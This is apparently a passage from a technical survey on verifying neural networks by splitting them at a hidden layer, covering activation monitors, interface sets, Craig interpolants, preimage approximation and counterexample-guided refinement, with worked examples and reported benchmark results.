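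*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports a test on a laboratory race track in which a monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of normal images. Cheng reduced this to 0.125% by drawing the monitor's set around bounds on the activations of slightly changed training images, as well as the recorded activations. The monitor still detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often. But with a camera taking 10 images per second, even the lower rate would mean 45 false alarms per hour. Cheng describes a rate of 1% as unacceptable for autonomous driving.

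Widening the boxes can make them much worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) monitored a small language model fine-tuned on medical questions. They widened each side of a box by Δ standard deviations of the recorded values. The monitor should accept the paraphrased medical questions and reject the others. The table shows how many questions it rejected.

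| Δ | Paraphrased medical questions | Anatomy | Biology | Nutrition | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64.4% | 84% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 45.4% | 70% | 87% | 82% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 39% | 53% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 9% | 22% | 34% | 39% | 55% | 54% |

Wu and colleagues improved this trade-off by changing the model's training. They added a penalty that keeps the activations of paraphrased questions close together, then chose Δ so that the monitor accepted 95% of medical questions in a calibration set. The monitor rejected 3% of the paraphrased test questions, 55% of the anatomy questions and 95% of the law questions. Each of the other subjects had only 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

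On larger image networks, detectors still raise false alarms far more often than a vehicle can tolerate. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) set the alarm threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images. The best variant of their method raised false alarms on 17.6% of normal CIFAR-10 images when the unfamiliar images were very different from them, and on 34.0% when they were similar. On ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, the rates were 22.4% and 66.2%. The problem extends beyond boxes, since the best competing method still had a rate of 59.8% in the last case.

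Some features that help these detectors would complicate a proof. Yahiaoui and colleagues tolerate a few monitored values outside the nearest box. If a monitor allows any two violations among 100 neurons, the suffix has to be safe on a union of 4,950 boxes, each with two neurons unbounded. Their default number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in a class. For CIFAR-10 this gives up to 70 boxes per class, or 700 suffix proofs in total. They also normalise the monitored values, so their boxes don't correspond to linear constraints on the activations.

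*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) defines its safe region by proof instead of from recorded data. It verifies a small module that chooses a robot's actions from the robot's state and a vector of hidden activations. Before deployment, a verifier divides the possible combinations of state and activations into a region where the module is provably safe and a region where it found no proof. Outside the safe region, a run-time shield replaces the proposed action only if that action is unsafe, so the shield has to be able to recognise an unsafe action. This is harder for a car's camera network, because the car has no independent record of where the road goes.

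### Adversarial inputs inside the set

An attacker may be able to change an image without triggering the monitor. Cheng's race-track monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm for any image that differs from a training image by at most a chosen amount per pixel, so it can't detect attacks of that size near the training data. This doesn't weaken a conditional proof if the property only concerns the output, because the suffix is safe on the whole set and an attacker can't produce an unsafe output without causing an alarm. For images this close to the training data, the guarantee is unconditional, because the monitor's construction proves that their activations lie in the set.

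The monitor can miss violations of a property that depends on the content of the image. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a right bend so that the prefix produces the same activations as it does for a training image of a left bend. The monitor raises no alarm because those activations were recorded. The classifier outputs 0, and the suffix steers left. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this image. A tighter set at the same cut would prevent the attack only if it also excluded the real left bend.

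An input whose activations fall inside a box does not necessarily resemble the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the inputs a box admits can form many separate polytopes, as with activation patterns. None of these studies tests its monitor against an attacker who knows the set and tries to stay inside it, so they leave open how easily an attacker could do this in practice.

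## Working back from the output: safe preimages and interpolants

CoVeNN's boxes and the sets drawn around recorded activations both start from the inputs, but a verifier can also start from the output. It computes a set of activations for which the suffix always produces an acceptable output, then tries to prove that the prefix's outputs always fall in that set. In the running example, the set is h1 + h2 ≤ 7, so the prefix proof needs only one bound.

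### Which way to approximate

The safe preimage B (called the weakest precondition in program verification) is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so a backward method computes an under-approximation, a simpler set that lies inside B. A forward method computes an over-approximation of the exact image E. The composition rule requires E ⊆ I ⊆ B. Using the backward method's set as I guarantees I ⊆ B, and using the forward method's set guarantees E ⊆ I. In either case, the other inclusion must still be proved.

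Approximating in the wrong direction can "prove" false properties. Suppose the property in the running example were y ≤ 0.9, which is false because y = 1 when x1 = 1. The safe preimage would then be h1 + h2 ≤ 5.8. If a tool over-approximated it as h1 + h2 ≤ 6.2, the prefix proof would succeed because the sum never exceeds 6. Under-approximating the exact image can cause the same error. If a tool kept only the part of the diamond where h1 + h2 ≤ 5, the suffix proof would succeed, but that part leaves out real activations such as (4, 2).

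Many tools over-approximate preimages. A split proof can still use them by applying them to the unacceptable outputs, because if a set contains every activation that leads to a violation, everything outside it is safe. In the running example, the activations in [0, 4] × [0, 4] that violate y ≤ 1.5 fill a triangle near the corner (4, 4), and both coordinates exceed 3 throughout it. Every activation in the large box with h1 ≤ 3 or h2 ≤ 3 is therefore safe. The prefix always satisfies this condition, since h1 + h2 ≤ 6. The complement of a box can therefore prove the property at this cut, although no single box can. The disadvantage is that the prefix proof must now establish an "or" condition. Inputs with x2 ≥ 0 give h2 ≤ 3, and the others give h1 ≤ 3.

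### Interface sets as Craig interpolants

Logicians have a name for a set that fits between E and B. Take two formulas that cannot both be true. A Craig interpolant is a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only variables that both contain. (This is the version common in verification, which reverses the original definition.) Now let the two formulas be these:

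- prefix formula: x is an allowed input and the prefix produces h from it
- failure formula: the suffix gives an unacceptable output on h

The formulas for the prefix and the suffix can be satisfied together only if some allowed input violates the property, so they contradict each other exactly when the property is true. They share only the activations h, so an interpolant is a condition on h that holds for every activation the prefix produces from allowed inputs and for none that lead the suffix to violate the property, which is the definition of a working interface set.

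In the running example, h1 + h2 ≤ c is an interpolant for every c from 6 to 7. Setting c = 5.9 would exclude the real activation (4, 2), and setting c = 7.1 would include (3.6, 3.5), where y = 1.55.

In *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, Rümmer (2025) describes the same use of interpolants in software, where they serve as assertions that divide a program into separately provable parts. He also states the theorem that an interpolant exists whenever two formulas contradict each other within a logical theory. In some theories the interpolant may need quantifiers ("for all" or "there exists"), which make it hard to work with. In linear arithmetic over the real numbers, there is always an interpolant without quantifiers.

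ReLU networks fit into that theory because h = ReLU(z) means "h = 0 and z ≤ 0, or h = z and z ≥ 0". So if linear inequalities describe X and Y, then at every cut, every true property has an interface set described by finitely many linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". E is one such set, but solvers have established methods for finding simpler ones.

With several cuts, the interface sets form a chain that Rümmer calls a sequence interpolant. A solver can compute the interpolants one at a time, each from the previous one, but most solvers that support sequence interpolants compute the whole chain from a single proof.

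Gopinath and colleagues also call their layer patterns interpolants. The next section covers a method for binarized networks that uses interpolants to guide its search.

### Reading an interpolant off a proof

Solvers can use Farkas' lemma to obtain interpolants in linear arithmetic. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, reduces to a false statement such as 0 ≤ -1. The weights therefore prove that the set has no solution. To get an interpolant, the solver uses the same weights but adds up only the inequalities from the prefix formula.

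In the running example both neurons are always on, so the prefix formula includes these inequalities:

- 0 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2 - h1
- 0 ≤ x1 - x2 + 2 - h2
- 0 ≤ 1 - x1

With weights 1, 1 and 2, the prefix's constraints add up to 0 ≤ 6 - h1 - h2. Adding the failure formula, 0 < h1 + h2 - 7, gives 0 < -1, a contradiction. The interpolant is the prefix's share of the sum, h1 + h2 ≤ 6. The inputs x1 and x2 must cancel within that share, because the failure formula does not contain them and the total has no variables.

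The solver can instead negate the failure formula's share, which gives h1 + h2 ≤ 7. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses both versions, and also an algorithm with an adjustable factor that produces interpolants between them. A factor of one half would give h1 + h2 ≤ 6.5 here.

Unstable neurons require case splits. The solver extracts an interpolant for each case and combines them, with "or" for a split in the prefix and "and" for a split in the suffix. In the L-shaped example again, h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(-x), and the smaller of the two must stay below 0.4. If x ≥ 0, then h2 = 0, which rules out a violation and gives the interpolant h2 ≤ 0. If x ≤ 0, the interpolant is h1 ≤ 0. Combining them gives "h1 ≤ 0 or h2 ≤ 0", a non-convex set that is enough to prove the property, which no convex interface set can do.

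Every leaf of the case tree can contribute an inequality, so an interpolant can be as complex as the proof. A proof with 2^20 leaves could yield about a million inequalities before simplification. A more basic problem is that extracting an interpolant from a proof about the whole network requires completing that proof, which already establishes the property. Interpolants can save work only if they come from smaller proofs or are reused in other proofs.

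Labbaf and colleagues measured how large interpolants become at the input layer rather than at a cut. Their first formula fixes every input to the values of one sample, and their second requires the network to choose a different class. The interpolant is a region around the sample in which the class never changes, so it under-approximates the preimage of that class. Fixing the inputs makes the proof easy. On an MNIST classifier with 200 hidden neurons, each interpolant took about 10 seconds to compute.

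The size of the interpolants depended heavily on the algorithm. Three of the five algorithms produced an average of 209 inequalities on MNIST, while the one designed to give the weakest interpolants, and so the largest regions, produced 67,331. The 209 equals the 200 hidden neurons plus the nine competing classes. Similarly, the count for a heart-attack model with 50 hidden neurons and two classes was 51, which equals the neurons plus the one competing class. This suggests that many of these regions are close to the one where every neuron keeps the status it has for the sample.

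Removing unnecessary inequalities can simplify the result a lot but takes time. For one algorithm on the heart-attack model, it reduced the average number of inequalities from 51 to 3.8 but raised the time from 0.04 to 17 seconds. On MNIST, this exhaustive reduction did not finish within the two-hour limit for 50 images.

Another option is to learn the interpolant instead of extracting it from a proof. *NIL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) samples points that satisfy each formula, trains a classifier to separate them, and checks whether the classifier's boundary is a valid interpolant. If it isn't, *NIL* adds the counterexamples to the samples and tries again. In one example, it found a single polynomial inequality where an earlier method needed a combination of four conditions. But the exact check can take doubly exponential time in the number of variables, which rules it out for a wide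 layer.

### Inverse abstraction, one layer at a time

Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, avoid reasoning about the whole network at once. For a set S of outputs, their algorithm computes an over-approximation of the preimage at every layer:

1. Sample inputs whose outputs lie outside S, and record their activations at each layer.
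2. Compute coarse bounds on every neuron by propagating forward from the input domain.
3. At the last layer, find an interpolant between "this layer maps h into S" and "h is one of the recorded activations".
4. Move back one layer and repeat, with the new set in place of S, until reaching the input.

Each set contains every activation within the bounds that leads to S, because a point that maps into the next set satisfies the first formula. It also excludes all the recorded activations, which keeps the sets from growing without limit. But the recorded activations are only a finite sample of what the prefix produces, so the set may still contain other real activations whose outputs fall outside S. A split proof would therefore need a separate proof for the prefix.

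To find an interpolant, the algorithm separates sampled regions with hyperplanes, checks the candidate and adds any counterexamples to the samples. The resulting interpolant is a union of polytopes. For an under-approximation, the user applies the method to the outputs outside S and takes the complement of the result.

The computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons per layer but almost linearly with depth, on networks with up to four hidden layers of at most 20 neurons. A layer-by-layer method should ideally scale this way with depth, since each added layer requires another proof of similar size. The exponential growth with width makes wide layers a serious obstacle.

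The approximations were accurate on small problems. Dathathri and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons to recognise which quadrant a point lies in. The upper and lower approximations let them determine whether the classification was robust for 49 of 50 points. Checking all the points took 1.4 seconds, not counting the time to compute the approximations.

They also analysed a controller that balances a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. The over-approximation for "left" was a union of two half-spaces and took less than five minutes to compute. A controller that used these two inequalities instead of the network still achieved a perfect score. Such a compact description would be ideal for an interface set, but this network had only four inputs and a simple task.

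The algorithm produces a set at every hidden layer, and any of these sets could be used as the specification where the network is split. The experiments used only the sets at the input.

### Half-spaces from the output constraint

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) over-approximates a preimage by an intersection of half-spaces. For each chosen direction c, its algorithm, INVPROP, computes a lower bound on c·x over all inputs x whose outputs lie in the given set. Ordinary bound propagation cannot do this because it uses constraints on the input but not on the output.

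INVPROP moves the output constraint into the objective as a weighted penalty. In the running example, suppose we want the smallest h1 in [0, 4] × [0, 4] that can occur together with y ≥ 1.5, or h1 + h2 ≥ 7. For any weight γ ≥ 0, consider

h1 + γ·(7 - h1 - h2).

On every activation that satisfies the constraint, the bracket is zero or negative, so the expression is at most h1. Its minimum over the box is therefore a lower bound on h1 for those activations. With γ = 0 this bound is 0, and with γ = 1 the expression becomes 7 - h2, which is at least 3. INVPROP searches for good weights by gradient ascent on a GPU, without needing a linear-programming solver.

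INVPROP can also bound hidden neurons under the output constraint, and then the bounds in every layer affect one another. In the running example, a violation requires h1 ≥ 3 and h2 ≥ 3. This means x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 - x2 ≥ 1, which leaves only the input (1, 0). But y is 1 there, so no violation exists. In larger networks, INVPROP has to go through the layers repeatedly. In one control benchmark, the repeated passes tightened the hidden-layer bounds by two orders of magnitude and shrank the volume of the final set by four orders of magnitude.

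Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP to controllers to find the states from which a system would enter an unsafe region. For a simple system with position and velocity, the computed sets of states were 2,500 times tighter than those from earlier work, and the computation was 2.5 times faster. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the sets were 257 times tighter and the computation was 3.29 times faster.

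The method also helps with ordinary robustness proofs. The verifier adds the constraint that the output is wrong and uses it to tighten the bounds on hidden-layer values. Kotha and colleagues used this to prove more properties than the previous best tools could on several benchmarks, including one with a 167,000-neuron model. The algorithm is now part of α,β-CROWN.

These hidden-layer bounds describe only activations that might accompany a violation for one input region, so they are not interface sets. A user could get an interface set by running INVPROP on the suffix alone, with a box at the cut as its input region, and taking the complement of the result. If the result is an intersection of m half-spaces, the prefix proof would have to show that every input violates at least one of the m inequalities.

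### Under-approximation by splitting

Linear bounds can also give an under-approximation directly. If U(h) is a linear upper bound on the output and the output must stay below 0.4, every activation with U(h) < 0.4 is safe. A linear lower bound L(h) gives an over-approximation, because every safe activation satisfies L(h) < 0.4.

The suffix in the L-shaped example computes h2 - ReLU(h2 - h1) on the unit square. Replacing the ReLU with its lower bound of zero gives the upper bound U = h2, so the region h2 < 0.4 is safe. This region has area 0.4, while the true safe preimage has area 0.64. It also leaves out (0, 1), an activation the prefix can produce, so the prefix proof fails. Splitting the ReLU fixes this. The output is exactly h1 where h2 ≥ h1 and h2 elsewhere, and the safe regions from these two cases together make up the entire safe preimage.

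With one linear bound and no case splitting, this method is ordinary back-substitution that pauses at the cut. If the verifier continues through the prefix with the same relaxations, it gets the same final bound as it would without pausing. A split proof can be more precise if it splits cases in the suffix or uses a stronger verifier for the prefix.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) builds a union of disjoint polytopes that lies inside the preimage. Its algorithm can stop at any time and return a valid under-approximation. *PREMAP* extends the approach to over-approximations. Both frameworks compute sets of inputs. One of *PREMAP*'s examples is a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that assigns each point to one of four parking lots.

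More splitting gives a more accurate result, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) attribute the limits of provable methods to the problem being #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. They instead train random decision trees to propose regions, then refine these by further sampling. This guarantees only with high confidence that nearly all of a region is safe. A region with a few unsafe points can't serve as an interface set, but a verifier could use a proposed region as a candidate and check it with an ordinary suffix proof.

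### Inner and outer sets together

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an under-approximation and an over-approximation in the same run, whereas *INVPROP* gives only outer sets and *PREMAP* needs separate runs. The gap between the two sets shows how much of the input domain remains undecided. The method is for networks with Bernstein polynomial activations, which have easily computed bounds, so it does not apply to ReLU networks.

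The algorithm divides the problem into cases, each with a box of inputs and an interval for every hidden neuron. In each case, it alternates between propagating bounds forward and working back from the target to narrow the intervals. If a case remains undecided, the algorithm splits the input or the neurons expected to reduce the gap most. Splitting p neurons into three intervals each would create up to 3^p cases (59,049 for p = 10), but a nested split creates at most 2p + 1 (21 for p = 10).

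Albool and Shoukry applied the method to a simulated running robot and to part of a small language model, but in both cases they analysed a substitute network. The guarantees hold for the substitutes, and only experiments connect the substitutes to the original systems.

### From the input layer to a cut

| Method | Where its sets lie | Approximation of the preimage | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues | Every layer, but the experiments use only the input | Over, or under by taking a complement | Union of polytopes |
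| Kotha and colleagues | Input, with bounds on hidden neurons along the way | Over | Intersection of half-spaces, or a union after splitting |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input | Under | Union of disjoint polytopes |
| *PREMAP* | Input | Under or over | Union of polytopes |
| Labbaf and colleagues | Input | Under | Linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" |
| Marzari and colleagues | Input | Under, with high confidence and a bounded error | Regions from decision trees |
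| Albool and Shoukry | Input | Under and over | Pieces defined by conditions on inputs and hidden neurons |

A user can apply the input-layer methods at a cut by treating the suffix as a separate network whose input is the cut layer. That layer may have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while many of the examples above have between two and eight. Halving a box once in each of 20 dimensions already gives more than a million pieces.

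The experiments described here also don't measure how often the activations of a real prefix fall inside a set computed backwards from the output. An under-approximation may cover 99% of the safe preimage's volume and still miss the activations that occur in practice, because the prefix's exact image can have zero volume, as it does with two inputs and 100 neurons at the cut. Dathathri and colleagues recommend verifying the network directly when a user needs only a few simple properties, because computing and handling the sets takes more work than the proofs themselves.

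## Counterexamples at the cut that no input produces, and how to refine

When a complete verifier can't prove the suffix, it returns a vector of hidden activations in the interface set for which the output is unacceptable. There may be no allowed input that produces this vector, in which case it is a spurious hidden-layer counterexample. In the running example, the suffix proof fails on the box [0, 4] × [0, 4] because y = 2 at (4, 4). An input that produces (4, 4) must satisfy x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 - x2 = 2, so x1 would have to be 2, but the largest allowed value is 1.

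Finding a spurious point doesn't show that the property is true. For the false property y ≤ 0.9, a verifier that looks for the largest violation in the box would return (4, 4), the same point found for the true property. The verifier must examine the prefix to determine whether a property holds.

### Testing a hidden point

If the interface set is a box, the verifier can find a point to test with almost no extra computation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* does this for input boxes, and the same method works for a suffix. Bound propagation gives a linear lower bound on the safety margin. This bound is smallest at the corner where coordinates with positive weights take their lower limits and those with negative weights take their upper limits. In the running example, the margin is 1.5 - y = 3.5 - h1/2 - h2/2, so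 the corner is (4, 4).

This corner minimises a bound on the margin, and that bound may be lower than the margin itself, so the verifier should first run the suffix on the point. In the L-shaped example, the smaller of h1 and h2 had to stay below 0.4, and relaxing the suffix's ReLU gave h2 as an upper bound on the output. That bound is 1 at (0, 1), but the real output there is 0. The relaxation caused the failure, so the verifier should split cases in the suffix before it changes the interface set.

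If the suffix really does fail at the point, a gradient search can look for an allowed input whose activations come as close to it as possible. In the running example, the squared distance from the prefix's output to (4, 4) is

2·(x1 - 2)² + 2·x2².

It is smallest at the input (1, 0), whose activations are (3, 3). The verifier then runs the whole network on this input. The activations don't have to match the hidden point exactly, because any allowed input with an unacceptable output disproves the property. The input (1, 0) disproves the property y ≤ 0.9.

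A failed search doesn't prove that no input produces this point, so the next step is to ask a solver whether any allowed input produces it exactly. Because the activations are fixed, the solver has no cases to split in the last ReLU layer of the prefix. A neuron with a positive value must be on, with a known pre-activation, and a neuron at zero must be off. The solver may still have to split many cases in earlier layers.

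### Asking about a region

A query about one point usually returns "no", which rules out only that point. With two inputs and 100 neurons at the cut, the exact image is at most a two-dimensional surface in 100 dimensions. The point that the suffix verifier picks will almost always lie off that surface, even if the surface passes through the unsafe region nearby. In the false version of the running example, no input produces (4, 4), but (3, 3) is a real violation.

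The prefix query should therefore cover a whole region where the suffix fails. A natural choice is to fix the suffix's neurons to the on/off statuses they have at the failing point. The suffix is then linear, so linear inequalities describe the activations that violate the property. The solver checks whether any allowed input leads into this region. Any such input is a real counterexample, and if there is none, the verifier can discard the whole region. The suffix of the running example has no ReLUs, so the region is everything in the box with h1 + h2 > 7. The prefix keeps this sum at or below 6, so a single query completes the proof.

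*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) addresses a similar question when its layer-by-layer analysis starts at a hidden layer. The question is whether any input that leads to a given set of activations has a different classification.

Larger regions mean fewer queries, but each query is harder. A single query covering every activation where the suffix fails is the original problem. If the solver handles one activation pattern at a time and the suffix has k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k regions, each with its own query on the prefix.

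### The refinement loop

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which repeatedly uses spurious counterexamples to refine an abstraction, comes from model checking. Most versions for neural networks simplify the network instead of cutting it. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes the general scheme, which verifies a simplified network and tests any counterexample on the original. If the counterexample is spurious, the scheme uses it to build a more precise network. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) simplifies the network by merging neurons. Its refinement step compares each merged neuron's value on the spurious input with the values of the original neurons, then splits off an original neuron that contributed a lot to the error.

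Those counterexamples are inputs, so one run of the original network is enough to test them. As *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) defines it, such an input is spurious if the original network's output on it meets the property. A counterexample at a cut is harder to test because the verifier has to search the prefix for an input behind it. The loop for a split proof works as follows:

1. Prove that the prefix maps the allowed inputs into the interface set.
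2. Try to prove the suffix on that set. If this succeeds, report a proof.
3. Otherwise, search for an allowed input behind the failing point or its region. If the network violates the property on an input found this way, report it.
4. If there is no such input, change the interface set, the input region or the cut, and start again.

CoVeNN skips the third step and tightens the widest intervals.

The simplest change, excluding only the failing point, makes no progress. Without (4, 4), the verifier can return (3.99, 4), where y = 1.995. The unsafe part of the box is a triangle with area 0.5, and removing any finite number of points leaves that area unchanged.

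Half-spaces work much better here. The gradient search has already found (3, 3), the real activation closest to (4, 4). The perpendicular bisector of the segment between these two points is h1 + h2 = 7, so the verifier can propose h1 + h2 ≤ 7 and try to prove it on the prefix. The proof succeeds because the sum never exceeds 6, and the suffix is safe on everything that remains. In a larger network, one half-space would usually remove only part of the unsafe region, and the next failed proof would give another point to exclude.

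A proposed half-space can also exclude activations that real inputs produce. The inequality h1 ≤ 3.5 excludes (4, 4), but it also excludes (4, 2), which the input (1, 1) produces, so the prefix proof fails. The verifier should store (4, 2) and reject any later proposal that excludes it.

Splitting the input region at x2 = 0 also proves the property, as shown earlier, while splitting at x1 = 0 leaves (4, 4) in one of the boxes. The spurious point shows which split will help. h1 is 4 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and h2 is 4 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = -1. These requirements conflict only in x2, so that is the input to split. In a deeper prefix, the linear bounds on each neuron give similar but less exact information.

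The verifier needs more pieces when the property has less margin. If it divides the input square into strips of width w along x2, the box for the worst strip gives y ≤ 1 + w/2. Proving the bound of 1.5 therefore takes two strips, and proving a bound of 1.01 would take 100. The single inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 6.02 at the cut would still be enough to prove the tighter bound.

If all this fails, the verifier can move the cut or merge the two parts. Merging removes the interface set and every spurious point with it. In the running example, a verifier that propagates linear bounds through the merged network gets y = x1 and finishes immediately. If there are several cuts, the verifier can merge only the two parts on either side of the problematic cut. Verifying the merged part takes more memory, and a single search has to handle more unstable neurons.

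### Points that no half-space can exclude

In the L-shaped example, every convex interface set contains the spurious point (0.5, 0.5), so the suffix verifier can return it no matter how many half-spaces are used to shrink the set. Any half-space that excludes this point also excludes (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are real activations. The same argument applies to every point in the convex hull of the exact image.

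A verifier can often detect such a point before it tries half-spaces. It runs the prefix on a sample of allowed inputs, records the activations and solves a linear program to check whether the failing point is a weighted average of them. Here the weights are 0.5 on (1, 0) and 0.5 on (0, 1). If such weights exist, the verifier has to divide the inputs, use a non-convex interface set, or change the cut. If they don't, the linear program provides a half-space that contains all the recorded activations but not the failing point. The verifier can then try to prove that the prefix maps every allowed input into that half-space.

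### When the loop ends

Some refinement rules never lead to an answer. In the running example, a verifier could add h1 + h2 ≤ 7 + 1/k for k = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each inequality is true and excludes some spurious points, but the verifier never reaches the required bound of 7.

Input splitting terminates if the property holds with some margin and the computed boxes shrink towards single points as the pieces get smaller. Without a margin, it may never terminate. In the running example, the property y ≤ 1 is true, but strips of width w only give an upper bound of 1 + w/2 on y.

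Excluding one activation pattern of the suffix at a time always terminates if the solver can decide every prefix query, because there are finitely many patterns. Merging also terminates, because at most K - 1 merges turn K parts back into the original network, and a complete verifier can then decide the property, given enough time. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also bases its termination argument on eventually returning to the original network, but adds that refinement is only useful if it reaches a conclusion before that point.

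### Searching a binarized network from the prefix side

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) avoids spurious points by starting from activations that some input produces. In a binarized network, nearly all weights and activations are -1 or 1. A neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold, which means that at least a certain number of yes/no conditions hold. In one of the paper's examples, a neuron with two inputs outputs 1 exactly when x1 = 1 or x2 = -1. These counting conditions translate exactly into Boolean logic, so a SAT solver, which decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula, can analyse the network without relaxing it.

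The formula for a robustness query splits into two parts. The generator describes the allowed changes to the image and the first block of the network. The verifier formula describes the remaining blocks and requires a wrong label. The two share only the variables for the activations at the cut. The search works as follows:

1. The solver finds an allowed change to the image that satisfies the generator, along with the activations it produces.
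2. It fixes these activations in the verifier formula. If the formula has a solution, the changed image is a real adversarial example and the search ends.
3. If the formula has no solution, the solver returns a core, a subset of the fixed activations that already rules out a wrong label.
4. The search adds a condition to the generator that forbids this combination of values, and returns to the first step.
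5. When the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust on this image.

The core makes the search practical. Suppose the cut has 200 neurons and the values of 20 of them are enough to guarantee the right label. Forbidding that combination rules out 2^180 activation vectors in one step, although the prefix may produce few of them. Narodytska and colleagues don't report how large their cores were.

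They call each core an interpolant. Strictly, each core is an interpolant between the fixed activations and the verifier formula, not between the generator and verifier formulas, because the generator allows activations that don't match the core. If the search ends in a proof, all the cores joined by "or" are an interpolant between the two full formulas, because every activation vector the prefix can produce matches at least one core and every vector that matches a core is safe. The search therefore builds an interface set as a union of simple pieces.

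The experiments used networks with four internal blocks and an output block, trained on MNIST and two harder variants, one with rotated digits and one with photographs in the background. Each dataset contributed 200 images, and each query had a limit of 300 seconds. The table compares the split search with the same SAT solver applied to the single formula. The times are averages over the queries each method solved.

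| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Single formula: solved | Time | Split search: solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 180 | 77.3 s | 171 | 34.1 s |
| MNIST | 3 | 187 | 77.6 s | 181 | 35.1 s |
| MNIST | 5 | 191 | 79.5 s | 188 | 36.3 s |
| Rotated digits | 1 | 179 | 57.4 s | 197 | 13.5 s |
| Rotated digits | 3 | 193 | 61.5 s | 198 | 13.7 s |
| Rotated digits | 5 | 196 | 62.7 s | 198 | 13.7 s |
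| Photographs in background | 1 | 191 | 18.3 s | 191 | 12.8 s |
| Photographs in background | 3 | 107 | 43.8 s | 119 | 44.6 s |
| Photographs in background | 5 | 104 | 48.8 s | 116 | 47.4 s |

The split search solved 1,559 of the 1,800 queries, 2% more than the 1,528 solved by the single formula. It was also about four times as fast on rotated digits and about twice as fast on ordinary ones. But it solved fewer queries on ordinary digits than the single formula did, so it seems to make many queries easier and a few much harder.

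Most of the additional solved queries may not be proofs. Narodytska and colleagues give the number of robustness proofs only for the images with photographs in the background. On those images, with changes of 3 and 5, the split search solved 24 more queries than the single formula, but only two of these were proofs and the other 22 were adversarial examples. This is plausible because finding an adversarial example takes only one candidate that works, while a proof has to cover all the activations that the prefix can produce.

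The search doesn't carry over directly to ReLU networks. Their activations are real numbers, so a core made of exact values such as h1 = 3 would exclude only a thin slice of the space. A ReLU version would have to turn each safe activation into a set of inequalities. In the running example, it could start from (3, 3), extend this point to the safe half-plane h1 + h2 ≤ 7, and find that the prefix produces no activations outside it.

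### Shrinking the region where a violation could be

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) also works with regions instead of points, partly because a concrete counterexample is hard to construct from linear bounds. Its tool, DeepSRGR, analyses the whole network without a cut. It first runs DeepPoly. For each wrong label that DeepPoly can't exclude, it defines a region by taking all of DeepPoly's linear inequalities and adding the condition that the wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. If a linear program shows that the region is empty, the tool rules out the label. Otherwise it uses linear programs to find new limits for every input and unstable neuron within the region, and runs DeepPoly again with those limits.

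Their example has two inputs between -1 and 1 and two outputs:

- y1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
- y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5)

The property is y2 > y1. The first ReLU is unstable, with a pre-activation between -2 and 2, and DeepPoly's lower bound on y2 - y1 is -0.5. Within the relaxation, a violation (y2 ≤ y1) requires x1 + 3·x2 ≤ -3. This limits x1 to between -1 and 0 and x2 to between -1 and -2/3, so the first pre-activation lies between -1/3 and 1. With these limits, DeepPoly's lower bound rises to 0.25. None of the remaining inputs can violate the property, so it holds.

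The tool can also make the region smaller because a network's output changes continuously. If the original image gets the right label and some changed image doesn't, the two scores must be equal somewhere between those images. The tool can therefore replace "at least as high" with "exactly as high". The same reasoning applies at a cut, so in the running example it would be enough to show that no input produces activations on the line h1 + h2 = 7.

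Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 50 MNIST images for each of four networks, with perturbations chosen to be difficult for each network.

| Hidden layers | DeepPoly proved | DeepSRGR proved | Average time of DeepSRGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 neurons | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes |
| 6 × 100 neurons | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes |
| 6 × 200 neurons | 14 | 25 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 9 × 200 neurons | 25 | 36 | 2 hours 29 minutes |

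The number of proofs rose from 72 to 127, but the slowest run took 17 hours, mainly because of the linear programs. These results used a limit of five rounds. With a limit of 20, the tool proved two of the 15 remaining properties on the smallest network, and with a limit of 50 it proved no more. In the regions that the tool could not exclude, no neuron's status changed after the ninth round. Once the statuses stop changing, further rounds don't help, and the verifier needs a different kind of refinement, such as a case split. The tool also ignores rounding errors, so its proofs hold only for exact arithmetic.

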